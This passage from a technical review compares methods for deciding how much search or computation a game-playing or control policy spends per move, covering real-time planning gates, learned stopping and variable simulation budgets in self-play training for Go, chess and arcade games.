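where τ is the price of a test. With five planets, firing without any test gave an average loss of 0.583, and a fixed number of tests in an exact simulator brought it down to 0.068. The manager ran more tests in scenes where an untested thrust missed by more. Hamrick and colleagues compared its total cost with that of the best fixed number of tests at each price, which is a stricter baseline than always running ten. The median saving was 15% with the exact simulator and 11% with a learned model. Letting the manager choose between an accurate model and a crude one helped little, and only 9% of those versions beat the best fixed number.

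In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), the network learns how to search. At each search step, it chooses a move to try in a learned model of the game and decides whether to return to the game's current state afterwards. The program solved 94.5% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 56.7% for the same training method without search, but it typically took 19 search steps before every real move, even in easy states.

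*Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) added an action that ends the search and a penalty for every step. The test was a nine-item packing problem in which a perfect packing earns 1. Two other versions add a bonus of 1 or 2 for a perfect packing. The scores below include the penalties, and the fixed program uses the best of six search lengths between 3 and 19.

| Bonus | Penalty per step | Adaptive score | Average steps | Best fixed score | Steps |
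|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.981 | 7.9 | 0.962 | 19 |
| None | 0.002 | 0.933 | 3.0 | 0.900 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 1.899 | 6.9 | 1.839 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | 3.8 | 1.600 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.672 | 19.8 | 2.767 | 19 |

In the second row, the adaptive program averaged three steps per move. One of the six fixed lengths was also three, and it scored no more than 0.900, so dividing the steps unevenly among moves probably helped. At the heaviest penalty, the adaptive program did much worse than the fixed one in both versions with a bonus. One possible reason is that search steps are penalized from the start of training, so the program learns to avoid them before it has learned to use them.

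In these programs, the designers set the same penalty for a planning step in every state. When a game continues during planning, the harm from the delay depends on the state, and the program can learn it from the game.

### A game that does not wait

In 2026, Muppidi and colleagues built Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake games that advance by one frame at a fixed rate, whether or not the program has finished planning. At each decision, a small network called the gate chooses to plan for k = 1, 2, 3 or 4 frames, and the planner runs 32 × k simulations. A fast policy controls the game for the first k − 1 frames. The program plays the planned move in the last frame, and then the gate chooses again.

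The fast policy is the planner's own network used without search. One pass takes about two milliseconds, so the policy can react to every new frame. The planner first plays the same k − 1 fast moves forward in the simulator, then searches from the resulting state. This is the state where its chosen move will take effect, and it may be quite different from the state where planning began.

The value of a state under the gate is

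V(sₜ) = E[ Σ from j = 0 to k − 1 of γʲ · rₜ₊ⱼ + γᵏ · V(sₜ₊ₖ) ]

Here rₜ₊ⱼ is the reward in each frame, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and the expectation is over the gate's choice of k and the course of the game. The equation has no term that penalizes computation. A long plan lowers the expected return only if the fast policy earns less reward during planning or leaves the program in a worse state.

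Suppose the gate chooses k = 4 in Pac-Man, with γ = 0.99 and nine frames per second. Each frame lasts 111 milliseconds, so the planner has 444 milliseconds for 128 simulations. The rewards and values here are invented.

| Frame | What happens | Reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The search starts and the fast policy moves | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The fast policy moves and eats a pellet | 10 | 9.9 |
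| 3 | The fast policy moves | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | The program plays the planned move and eats a pellet | 10 | 9.7 |
| Afterwards | The new state is worth 500 | – | 480.3 |

The four-frame plan is worth 499.9 in total, so it is better than planning for a single frame if that is worth 485. Now suppose a nearby ghost has a 0.1 probability of catching Pac-Man at the end of frame 3, which would end the game. The planned move is just as good as before, but the game may end before Pac-Man can make it, so the four-frame plan is worth only 450.9. The program should then choose the short plan if that is still worth 485.

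The factor γᵏ puts plans of different lengths on the same time scale. If training discounted the four-frame decision only once, the final state would contribute 495 instead of 480.3, and long plans would be overvalued.

Muppidi and colleagues first train an AlphaZero-style planner and freeze it. They then train the gate with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more likely when its result is better than expected. The gate's inputs are the game screen, features from inside the planner's network and that network's value estimate. The gate needs only one quick pass, so the objection that deciding how long to think also takes thought has little force.

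### Results in five games

Muppidi and colleagues also trained gates for Speed Hex on an 11×11 board and Speed Go on a 9×9 board. The board does not change while a player thinks, but every simulation uses one tick of that player's clock. A player whose clock runs out continues without search. The gate chooses among 2, 8, 32 and 128 simulations in Hex and among 16, 32, 64 and 96 in Go. The scores are averages over five clock settings from 300 to 4,100 ticks.

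| Game | Gate | Best fixed budget | Which budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,370 | 2,149 | 3 frames |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 27.6 | 3 frames |
| Snake | 16.54 | 14.91 | 1 frame |
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 0.43 | 128 simulations |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 0.51 | 64 simulations |

In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the program runs 32 simulations per frame whether it always plans for one frame, always plans for four, or lets the gate choose. The gains of 10%, 65% and 11% therefore come from timing, with no saving in computation. In Tetris the gate never chose three frames, although three was the best fixed budget. It either reacted quickly or planned for longer, depending on the board, whereas a fixed budget is a compromise between the two.

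The scores in the clock games are averages from matches between the programs. If all programs faced the same opponents, the gate was about 105 Elo stronger than the best fixed budget in Hex and about 56 Elo stronger in Go.

Muppidi and colleagues report that a program that chose its budget at random scored well below every fixed budget, though they give no figures for it in these tests. Varying the budget therefore does not help by itself. In a stricter version of Speed Hex, in which a player who runs out of time loses immediately, the gate scored 90% against random choice but only 69% against a fixed budget of 32. Muppidi and colleagues consider this version easier because a gate can win many games just by using its time carefully.

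One hand-written rule was greedy and always took the largest budget, while the other followed a bell curve that spent more simulations in the middle of the game. The greedy rule scored higher in Hex (0.46), and the bell curve scored higher in Go (0.50). As described, the greedy rule in Hex is the same as the fixed budget of 128 simulations, which scored 0.43. Either the two differ in some detail, or chance can shift a score by 0.03.

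Neither rule uses the board or the results of the search. The baselines did not include Baier and Winands' STOP rule, which uses visit counts and was the strongest in their tests. The results therefore show that a learned gate beats simple clock rules, but not whether it beats stronger rules. Muppidi and colleagues could also compare the gate with a copy that has the same average timing, as Baier and Winands did for their rules.

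### Difficulty and urgency

In a game that doesn't wait, the best budget depends on both difficulty and urgency. Difficulty is how much a longer search improves the move. Urgency is how much the program loses by acting on that search later. Planning for another frame pays if

improvement in the move > loss from the delay

The definitions of a hard state given earlier cover only the left side.

The Pac-Man gate usually planned for one frame when a ghost was near, two when it was at a middle distance and four when it was far away. States near a ghost may well be hard, but they are also the most urgent. Muppidi and colleagues summarise the gate's behaviour as deep planning in dangerous or constrained states, which fits Tetris and Snake but is the opposite of what the gate did in Pac-Man.

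In Tetris, the gate planned longest on crowded boards, even though pieces have less time to fall there. The board is 20 rows high and a piece falls one row per frame. On the nearly empty boards where the gate chose one frame, the stack was about 3.5 rows high, so a new piece had about 16 frames to fall. On crowded boards, the stack was about 12 rows high, which left about eight frames, and a four-frame plan takes half of those. The delay probably does less harm than in Pac-Man because the fast policy can keep steering the piece while the planner works. The average planning time also varied slightly with the shape of the piece, from 2.66 frames for the J-piece to 2.98 for the Z-piece.

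The Snake gate mostly planned for one frame. It chose three-frame plans more often when the snake's body left few safe squares, especially just after the snake had eaten and grown, when their share rose from 3.2% to 13.5%.

A difficulty signal that works in chess could therefore fail in Pac-Man. If the top two moves are close and the visits are still shifting, a rule such as CLOSE or Virtual MCTS keeps searching, even when a ghost is about to arrive. The gate's choices are also poor labels for difficulty, because they reflect only the balance between difficulty and urgency. With an exact simulator, researchers could measure the two separately. For difficulty, they could pause the game and compare the moves found with 32 and 128 simulations. For urgency, they could let the fast policy play three frames and measure how much value the program loses before a move of the same quality takes effect.

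In the clock games, urgency comes mainly from the remaining time. With 300 ticks, the gate strongly favoured the smallest budget, while with 4,100 ticks it used all four budgets much more evenly. The same trained network handled every clock setting.

In *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026), planning takes time but the world stays still meanwhile, so only difficulty varies between states. The program moves towards a goal in mazes and similar tasks, and either uses a fast policy for one step or makes a plan of k steps. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step taken, plus α for each step planned. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 6 for a four-step plan and 4 for four fast steps, so planning reduces the total penalty if it shortens the rest of the route by more than two steps. The program judges difficulty by the uncertainty of the fast policy, which consists of several networks. In tasks with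 continuous actions, for example, it measures how far the networks' proposed actions differ.

The program reached its goals sooner than programs that always planned or always reacted. When Labiosa and Hanna removed inputs one at a time, the uncertainty and the record of recent decisions mattered most. They did not give the raw state to the network that makes the choice, because the network could then misjudge unfamiliar states, as the fast policy does. Muppidi and colleagues' gate receives the whole screen, so it may have the same weakness.

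### The gate on real hardware

During training, the game waits for each search and then advances by k frames, so a slow search never misses its deadline. To test whether this matters, Muppidi and colleagues ran Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake on one graphics processor and the planner on another, without retraining. They tried three types of processor and five speeds from 8 to 12 frames per second, for a total of 45 settings across the three games.

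At nine frames per second, scores stayed close to those in simulation in all three games. On the fastest processor, the search took 122 milliseconds on average, well under the 444 available for a four-frame plan. Slower processors missed more deadlines at higher frame rates. In Tetris, the slowest processor missed 0.05% of its deadlines at eight frames per second and 51% at twelve. In Pac-Man at twelve frames per second, the fastest processor missed 4% and the middle one 30%. Scores fell less than one might expect from these missed deadlines, possibly because the fast policy keeps playing when a plan is late.

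### Limits of the gate

The method needs a simulator that predicts exactly what will happen during the delay. If a ghost turns left when the simulator predicted a right turn, the planner has prepared a move for a state that never occurs. A learned model would make such errors more often in longer plans, which would make long budgets less attractive.

The planner is frozen, so the gate can adapt to the planner's weaknesses but can't correct them. Muppidi and colleagues trained four planners per game, each with a different fixed delay, and tested them at every delay. The choice of planner can matter a great deal. In Tetris with a two-frame delay, for example, the best planner scored 85.0 and the worst 11.4. Training the planner and gate together might bring further gains, but it would be harder because each would be learning while the other changed.

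The gate can choose among only four budgets, which Muppidi and colleagues set by hand for each game. It also commits to a budget before the search starts, so the program can't move early if the search settles in the first frame of a four-frame plan, or keep searching if it finds a refutation in the last. Adding a stopping rule would make the length of the delay uncertain, and the planner needs that length to predict where its move will take effect.

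Muppidi and colleagues tested how the gate uses its inputs by replacing one at a time with zeros. In Pac-Man, hiding the elapsed time lowered the score from 2,246 to 1,571, while hiding the screen did not lower it. The gate also did less planning late in the game. Some of its success in Pac-Man may therefore come from using the elapsed time, although a network can also fail simply because it was not trained on inputs of zeros. In Tetris, hiding either the screen or the planner's features cut the score from 44.0 to about 34.

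### Learned stopping when the world waits

Salla and Stepputtis, whose stopping recursion appeared earlier, also published experiments in 2026 on a policy that learns when to stop computing. It uses no tree search, and the environment pauses while it computes. A network turns the state into a list of numbers and refines it up to eight times with the same small block. After each refinement, the network outputs an action and a probability of stopping.

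Suppose a policy can take at most four steps, and its probabilities of stopping after each of the first three, if it gets that far, are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25. The chance of stopping at step 2 is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, because the policy must first continue past step 1. The chances of stopping at each of the four steps are 0.2, 0.48, 0.08 and 0.24, for an average of 2.36 steps. Training treats the stopping step and the action as one decision, so a good result makes both more likely, and a small penalty discourages extra steps. At test time, the policy stops at the first step where the stopping probability is above 0.5, which is step 2 in this example.

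Salla and Stepputtis compared this policy with fixed numbers of steps on 12 tasks, training each version five times. The policy averaged 3.3 steps. It scored higher than the best fixed policy with up to eight steps on seven tasks, matched it on one and scored lower on four. Only three of the seven gains were statistically significant. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Learned stopping | Average steps | Best fixed policy | Steps |
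|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (walking through a maze) | 0.521 | 3.2 | 0.510 | 4 |
| PickCube (lifting a cube) | 0.493 | 3.5 | 0.491 | 4 |
| StackCube (stacking cubes) | 0.458 | 3.8 | 0.451 | 4 |
| Scene (handling several objects) | 0.417 | 5.1 | 0.408 | 8 |
| RareEvent (stacking with occasional slips) | 0.592 | 1.9 | 0.634 | 1 |
| FourRooms (finding a goal in a grid) | 0.951 | 2.4 | 0.973 | 8 |

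The paper reports that learned stopping makes each decision 31% to 44% faster than eight fixed steps on four tasks. But in PickCube, four fixed steps were about as good as learned stopping. Based on the measured times, four fixed steps would take about 0.61 milliseconds per decision. Learned stopping took 0.57, which is a saving of about 7% over four steps, compared with the reported 38% over eight.

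The policy used more steps where they helped more. In PickCube, it averaged 1.8 steps while the robot arm approached the cube, 5.7 while the arm grasped it and 6.2 while the arm steadied it. Forcing the policy to stop after one step made little difference during the approach but lowered later reward by 0.069 during steadying. Two extra steps would still have added 0.053 during steadying, but only 0.005 during the approach. An ideal division would make these marginal gains about equal, so the policy should have shifted even more steps to the later phases, within the limit of eight.

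To test whether the policy thinks longest where it matters, Salla and Stepputtis forced roughly its longest quarter of decisions to stop after one step. On the nine tasks where it had beaten the fixed policy tuned for a limit of eight steps, this lowered the score by 0.089 on average. Shortening the same number of randomly chosen decisions lowered it by 0.043. But shortening long decisions removes more steps. When the random cuts removed the same total number of steps, the loss was 0.078. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from the amount of computation removed, and only about 0.012 from which decisions lost it.

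They also chose the number of steps using facts from the simulator, such as whether the gripper was touching the cube. With the same trained network, this raised the score to 0.676 in PickCube and 0.737 in AntMaze, far above the scores from learned stopping. These versions may have used more steps on average, so better choices may not explain the whole gap. Even so, recognising which states benefit from more computation seems to be a larger obstacle than the computation itself.

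Another version learned to stop when the next step would barely change its action probabilities, like rules that stop a search once its move preferences stop changing. In AntMaze it scored the same as the policy trained on results, but used 3.7 steps compared with that policy's 3.2. The policy trained on results used fewer steps on 11 of the 12 tasks, which makes sense because changing the action doesn't always change the outcome.

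Learning from results can also make a policy stop too early. Salla and Stepputtis tried 20 training settings in FourRooms, and in all of them learned stopping did worse than a fixed policy with the same average number of steps, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. In RareEvent, most of the gain over the fixed policy tuned for up to eight steps came from an extra training task, in which the network predicts future reward after every refinement. Adaptive stopping added only 0.002.

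### Reasoning length in language models

Language models can also learn how much reasoning to write before answering. According to *How should LLM agents spend their test time compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one method trains models with a reward based on the value of computation, so that they add reasoning steps only if these raise expected accuracy enough. It reduced the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, by roughly 20% to 37% with no loss in performance. Removing steps can save much less time than the number of steps removed suggests. When Salla and Stepputtis added their refinement block to the language model GPT-2, learned stopping removed 49% of the refinements but made each decision only 7.8% faster, because running GPT-2 itself took most of the time. These problems stay fixed while the model computes, but in the Stanford SALT Lab's real-time version of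 Snake, the game continues. Language-model agents that react quickly often get trapped in dead ends, while agents that plan miss food because they respond too slowly.

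## Variable budgets during self-play training

In a match, extra simulations help only if they lead to a better move. In self-play training, the network also learns from every search, so a budget that works well in matches can work badly in training. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) distinguishes between a trained program's search for its best move and the search used during training to produce better examples for the network.

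### What a training search produces

A search in self-play chooses the next move of the game, and its visit distribution becomes the policy target, which the network learns to predict. The search also affects who wins, and the result of the game becomes the value target for every recorded position. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, AlphaZero's training reduces

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · ln p(a)

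for each position. Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the visit distribution and p is the policy prior.

As *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes, the program records the policy target as soon as the search ends, but has to wait until the game ends for the value target. A chess game of 104 moves, the average length in Braun's final run, can supply about a hundred policy targets but only one result. That result is also noisy, because one random exploratory move can turn a win into a loss and change the value target of every position in the game.

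Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, started many games from positions that had come up earlier, which gave them more game results from the same number of positions. In 9×9 Go, their program finished about 147 games per training step, compared with 75 for standard AlphaZero. Its network predicted results more accurately, and at the end of training the program won about 65% of its games against the standard version. The starting positions were also more varied, which may explain part of the gain.

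The search budget affects the value and policy targets in opposite ways. If games last 104 moves, a program with 62.4 million simulations can play 1,000 games at 600 simulations per move or 6,000 games at 100. The smaller budget gives the network six times as many game results for training its value predictions, although the play is weaker. But a short search often stays close to the network's prior, so its policy targets contain little that the network doesn't already predict.

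### KataGo's random mixture

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, proposed playout cap randomization as a way around this conflict for the Go program KataGo. The method gives a full search to a random quarter of the moves and a fast search to the rest. The limits were 600 and 100 playouts at first and rose to 1,000 and 200 after two days. Only the positions with a full search go into the training data. The fast searches let games finish sooner, and they run without exploration noise to make play as strong as possible.

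At the first pair of limits, the average budget is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225. The table compares the mixture with two fixed budgets, using the same total number of simulations for each. Output is scaled so that the fixed budget of 600 equals 1. The comparison assumes games of equal length and ignores simulations kept from one move to the next.

| Budget | Games | Recorded positions | Simulations behind each policy target |
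|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 600 | 1 | 1 | 600 |
| Fixed 225 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 225 |
| Random mixture | 2.67 | 0.67 | 600 |

The mixture produces as many game results as the fixed budget of 225 and policy targets as deep as those from the fixed budget of 600, but it records only a quarter of the positions.

Wu tested the mixture in training runs of about two days, and it did better than fixed limits of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600. KataGo reached 1,329 Elo with the mixture and 1,242 without it, and training without it took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. Two of the fixed limits, 200 and 250, are close to the mixture's average of 225, so the gain doesn't come from a smaller average budget.

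The program chooses between a fast and a full search at random, so the gain doesn't come from recognising hard states. The random choice also keeps the recorded positions representative of the games. If the program gave full searches only to hard positions and recorded only those, the network would rarely train on easy ones.

KataGo has one rule that depends on the state. It never resigns in self-play, but when the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, it lowers both the search limit and the probability of recording the position, so positions with shorter searches have less influence on training. At a 1% chance, the limit should be 200 simulations and the probability of recording 0.28. The formula printed in the paper swaps the two limits, which would lengthen the searches as the game became more one-sided.

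Trudeau and Bowling found that playout cap randomization also helped their program learn Connect Four faster. However, they measured progress per training step, and each step begins after a set number of new training examples. If the program records only its full searches, as KataGo does, it has to play more moves for each step, so the comparison doesn't show that the method saves computation.

### Fast and full searches in chess

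Braun tried a similar mixture in chess, with 600 simulations on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The average is 262.5 simulations per move, of which the smaller searches account for 112.5, or 42.9%. At KataGo's initial limits, their share was a third. The smaller searches supplied none of the main policy targets, but they still had some influence on training because they were used to choose moves, affected game results and helped determine which positions later games started from.

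The mixture has less to improve in chess. KataGo's main run recorded about 57 positions per game from roughly a quarter of the moves, so its games must have lasted well over 200 moves, about twice as long as Braun's chess games. A chess program therefore gets about twice as many game results from the same number of moves. Braun adds that chess positions often have clearer outcomes and that the network was already learning to predict results. Extra games therefore helped less, and losing policy targets hurt training.

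Braun abandoned the scheme for these reasons, and the final program searches every recorded move to the same limit. The reasons plausibly explain why the method might not transfer from Go to chess, but Braun gives no match result to show how much strength the program gained or lost with it.

### Cheap searches at the end of the game

An earlier version of Braun's program varied the budget by game phase. Very long endings were filling the training data with noisy positions, so the program searched late positions less and left them out of the main training targets. The network then had few examples of how to finish a winning endgame, and the program had only shallow searches to make up for this. It often failed to win these endgames before the move limit.

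When a game reached the limit, the program had no result to use as the value target, so it used the estimate from the previous move's search for the whole game. That search was one of those with fewer simulations. At the worst point, 27–32% of games reached the limit, and 36–38% of new training positions had such an estimate as their value target. These poor targets made the network worse at judging positions, which led to more unfinished games.

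Braun restored full searches in the endgame and ran another full search wherever a game was cut off. The program learned to win its endgames again, but several other settings changed at about the same time, so it is unknown how much the longer searches contributed. A shallow search in a won endgame can spoil only one game in a match, but in Braun's training it also affected the targets for the opening and middlegame.

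### Choosing the budget by difficulty

Braun also tried three ways to match the budget to the position and judged them by four measures that can conflict: the strength of the chosen move, the target's agreement with a much deeper search, the strength of the next network, and the speed of training.

The simplest attempt was to stop a search once its most-visited move seemed impossible to overtake. Records of finished searches suggested that this could remove about 15% of the simulations in the low-budget searches, or 6.4% of the total. The records contained only final visit counts, so it was impossible to tell from them when a search could safely have stopped.

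In the offline study described earlier, thresholds based on visit concentration tended to stop the search in the contested positions where searching helped most, so Braun dropped them without testing them in training.

Even a correct rule of this kind guarantees less in training than in a match, because the network learns from the whole visit distribution, not just the leading move.

The next attempt used a learned allocator, in which an extra network output predicted how far the policy at each of several budgets would be from the policy of a deep search. The program adjusted this prediction using the current search results, and a controller kept the average budget close to its target. The allocator gave more search to contested positions, as intended. It achieved about 23% of the possible improvement in agreement with deep search, and its training targets were about as accurate as those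 of a uniform search with 1.18 times the budget.

In Braun's fixed-network tests, strength rose by 81 Elo per doubling of simulations. At that rate, 18% more simulations would be worth about 19 Elo in a match. In training, however, repeated attempts with the allocator ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo behind comparable training without it.

### Accurate targets that teach little

Under the loss given earlier, a training step pushes the network's raw score for move a in proportion to π(a) − p(a), the target minus the network's own prediction. A target equal to the prior therefore gives no push. The table shows two invented positions with moves A and B. Both distances are sums of absolute differences.

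| | Easy position | Hard position |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (A, B) | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% |
| Target from a short search | 71%, 29% | 60%, 40% |
| Target from a deep search | 72%, 28% | 20%, 80% |
| Short target's distance from the deep target | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Short target's distance from the prior | 0.02 | 0.20 |

A short search gives a very accurate target in an easy position, but the network learns almost nothing from it. Braun's allocator gave more than a third of positions an average of about 0.36 of the normal budget, and almost 9% of positions an eighth of the normal budget. The resulting policies were close to the prior, yet they counted fully in training. Braun suggests this may be why learning suffered, since agreement with a deep search doesn't measure how much a target will improve the next network.

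This explanation is probably incomplete. The network would have learned little from a deep search of a position that really is easy, and the allocator moved the saved simulations to harder positions. Some of the loss may therefore come from positions that only looked easy. Suppose the allocator marks 100 positions as easy, and a deeper search would shift the policy by 0.04 in 95 of them and by 1.0 in the other five. The average error is only 0.088, but those five positions account for 57% of what the network would have learned from the deeper searches.

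Weaker moves may have hurt training further by making the game results less reliable. The allocator could also have reinforced its own mistakes, because a short search returns a target near the prior, which makes the network more confident and the position look even easier. Braun's experiments don't separate these causes. A useful test would be to keep the allocator but give the shallow targets less weight, much as KataGo does in decided games.

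Braun's final program searches every recorded position to the same limit and varies how often it trains on each one. It picks 70% of its training samples according to how much the search changed the network's move probabilities, and the other 30% at random. The program can therefore use the search results to favour instructive positions, without having to predict them before the search.

### Simulations saved and time saved

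Braun's last attempt used a learned stopper during the search to determine from the growing tree when to stop. All versions started from the same network and training data. The most aggressive setting skipped about 14% of the simulations, but the training cycle became only about 3% faster.

Half of the self-play processes keep running while the network trains, so finishing games faster may not shorten the cycle by the same amount. In an invented example, a block of training takes 100 seconds, and the games for the next block, played at the same time, take 103 seconds. If the games need 14% less time, they finish in 89 seconds, but the next block still can't start until the current one ends at 100 seconds. The cycle becomes 3% shorter, and the self-play processes spend the rest of the saved time waiting.

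Self-play and training also compete for the same graphics processors. In a separate test, Braun kept all the self-play processes running during training instead of half of them. The program searched 22% faster but trained 46% slower, and the estimated length of a full cycle fell only from 113 to 111 seconds.

The stopper had no clear effect on strength. At one setting the program was 1.7 Elo weaker than the baseline, with a standard error of 9.9, and at the other it was 4.2 Elo stronger, with a standard error of 10.1. The first result is compatible with a loss of up to 21 Elo or a gain of up to 18. Braun estimates that the faster cycle added about one Elo over three hours. A match would need roughly 400 times as many games to detect a gain that small.

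When self-play has time to spare, the program could use the skipped simulations to search hard positions longer without lengthening training. Braun's experiment only removed simulations, so adding them to hard positions would test whether the stopper can find those positions.

Uneven budgets can also slow a graphics processor by leaving its batches partly empty. Braun's program advances 512 games together and sends up to 320 positions to the processor at a time. In the test with fast and full searches, the fast searches finished first, leaving only about 128 games with searches still running. Each of these games supplied one position at a time, so the program filled only 86 of the 320 places.

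A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that every batch takes the same time, all 512 games start their searches together, and each game contributes one position per round.

| Budget | Simulations | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| 600 for every game | 307,200 | 960 |
| 600 for a quarter, 150 for the rest | 134,400 | 690 |
| The same mixture with full batches | 134,400 | 420 |

The mixture removes 56% of the simulations but only 28% of the batches. Any adaptive budget can have this problem, because searches of easy positions finish early and those games then have to wait unless the program can start their next searches immediately.

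Braun filled more of each batch by letting each game evaluate four positions at a time, which raised the average batch size to about 268 and made the search about 20% faster. But parallel simulations are less well informed, which weakens short searches most. Evaluating 16 positions at a time lowered a fixed network's rating by about 45 points with 1,000 simulations per move and by about 235 points with 100.

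### Virtual MCTS in training

Ye and colleagues had more success with an adaptive budget. Throughout training in 9×9 Go, their program stopped each search once its projected visit distribution had settled. The average number of simulations changed as the network learned but stayed well below the limit of 150. The program's win rate remained close to that of one that always used 150 simulations, while programs with smaller fixed budgets lost more strength.

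The two projects differ in several ways. The figures for Braun come from the final run, and most of the adaptive tests were shorter.

| | Ye and colleagues | Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 9×9 Go | Chess |
| Simulations per move | Up to 150 | 300, rising to 600 |
| Graphics processors | 6 for self-play, 1 for training, 1 for evaluation | 8, shared by self-play and training |
| Length of training | 24 hours | 2.5 days |
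| Positions | 100 million | 209 million |

When self-play runs on separate processors, its searches don't compete with training for compute, and shortening them speeds up the whole cycle whenever the trainer is waiting for games. Ye and colleagues give only one training time for Go, so we don't know how many hours the rule saved. Their training targets may matter more. They project each short search to the full budget before training on it, which should make the target more like that of a full search. Braun's allocator used the short searches' own policies as targets. Stopping early is also less risky with a limit of 150 simulations than with one of 600.

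The results also conflict less than they appear to. The four-point gap in win rate between Virtual MCTS and its fixed budget is uncertain enough to allow for a loss of about 75 Elo, which is within the 60 to 100 Elo that Braun's allocator lost. Ye and colleagues also gave every program the same number of positions. A fixed program at 30 simulations per move therefore used only a fifth of the search computation of one at 150, and could have played five times as many games with equal computation.

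### How many simulations to use in training

The best fixed budget for training can be surprisingly small. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with six budgets, keeping the total number of simulator evaluations the same. They tested each network without search against the same opponent. The columns show the win rate after different amounts of training, measured in millions of simulator evaluations.

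| Simulations per move | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 4 | 61% | 75% | 85% | 85% |
| 8 | 69% | 79% | 85% | 86% |
| 16 | 57% | 80% | 88% | 89% |
| 32 | 34% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| 64 | 15% | 34% | 59% | 72% |

After 800 million evaluations, eight simulations per move gave the best result. A program that uses 64 simulations generates only an eighth as many positions with the same computation, and its network receives far fewer updates. With longer training, 16 simulations matched eight and then did slightly better. On the 19×19 board, 16 was the most efficient of the four budgets tested, the largest of which was 256.

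These figures count only simulator evaluations. With eight simulations per move, the network has eight times as many positions to learn from as with 64, and training on them takes time too. On hardware like Braun's, where training and self-play share the processors, the best budget could therefore be larger. The networks were also tested without search, and the budget that does best in that test may not be the one that would produce the strongest program with search.

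Ota and colleagues also trained a network without search, using a different learning method. It reached 89% after 800 million evaluations, while AlphaZero needed four to five times as many to match it. They caution that the result concerns efficiency, and that search may still produce a stronger program when computation is plentiful.

A budget can also be too small for visit counts to make a good target. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) trained MuZero with five simulations per decision on Ms. Pacman, which has up to 18 actions. When all 18 are available, at least 13 get no visits, so their target is zero even if the network gave them high priors. A version that calculated its policy from the priors and values instead of counting visits learned faster and ended up stronger. With 24 or more simulations, the two performed about equally well.

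The later Go results show that this threshold doesn't always hold. An empty 9×9 board has 82 legal moves, yet ordinary AlphaZero still learned well on it with eight simulations, though it never got above 19% with two.

### Raising the budget as training proceeds

If the best budget grows with the amount of training, a program can start with short searches and lengthen them later. Braun's schedule goes through 300, 400, 500, 600 and 800 simulations, and the program reported in the paper came from the 600-simulation stage. The short searches produce games quickly while the network is weak, and the longer ones provide better training targets once it has learned the basics. KataGo's limits also rise during training, which increases its average budget from 225 to 400. Neither project reports a test that isolates the effect of the schedule by comparing it with a constant budget.

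*MiniZero* (2023) raises the budget without increasing the total. In its example, training has 300 rounds and an average of 16 simulations per move. Every round starts with two simulations. The method then repeatedly uses up to half of what remains to raise a group of late rounds to a target:

| Rounds | Simulations per move |
|---|---|
| 1–279 | about 6 on average |
| 280–290 | 100 |
| 291–300 | 200 |

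The last 21 rounds, or 7% of the total, use nearly two thirds of the simulations. This makes sense if a weak network can learn from shallow searches and the final network benefits most from deep ones.

Ota and colleagues' table is consistent with such a schedule, because 16 simulations overtook eight as training went on. But each program kept the same budget throughout, so the table doesn't show whether switching from eight to 16 would do better than using 16 from the start.

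All these schedules give every position in a stage the same limit, regardless of how hard it is. They also complicate tests of adaptive budgets. If an adaptive rule uses fewer simulations early in training and more later, that timing alone may improve results.

### Why the baseline has to be tuned

When the fixed budget is too large, almost any reduction makes training more efficient. After the same 800 million evaluations, Ota and colleagues' AlphaZero won 34% of its games with 32 simulations per move and 57% with 16, a gain of about 164 Elo. An adaptive program with a limit of 32 and an average of 16 could show much of that gain even if it couldn't tell hard positions from easy ones. With a fixed budget of eight, AlphaZero won 69% of its games, so an adaptive program that won 57% would be about 90 Elo weaker.

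The experimenter has to try several fixed budgets and compare the adaptive program with the best of them. The best budget depends on how long training lasts, so an experimenter who relies on short pilot runs can choose the wrong one. If the goal is to save time, all versions should train for the same number of hours on the same hardware, including time spent on network updates and lost to unfilled batches. Each version also needs several training runs, but Braun notes that most of the chess experiments used only one starting seed or a short continuation.

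Wu's comparison with five fixed limits comes close to this standard. Braun's fixed schedule had a practical justification, but Braun doesn't claim it was optimal, so further tuning might have improved the baseline that beat the allocator. Ye and colleagues varied the fixed budget but not the number of positions, so their results don't show how a smaller budget would have done with the same total computation.

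Tests of adaptive budgets in training need a second control that uses the same mixture of long and short searches but assigns them to positions at random. Without it, a gain could come from the mixture itself. KataGo gained about 87 Elo from such a mixture, although it ignored difficulty. Baier and Winands used timing copies for a similar purpose in match play.
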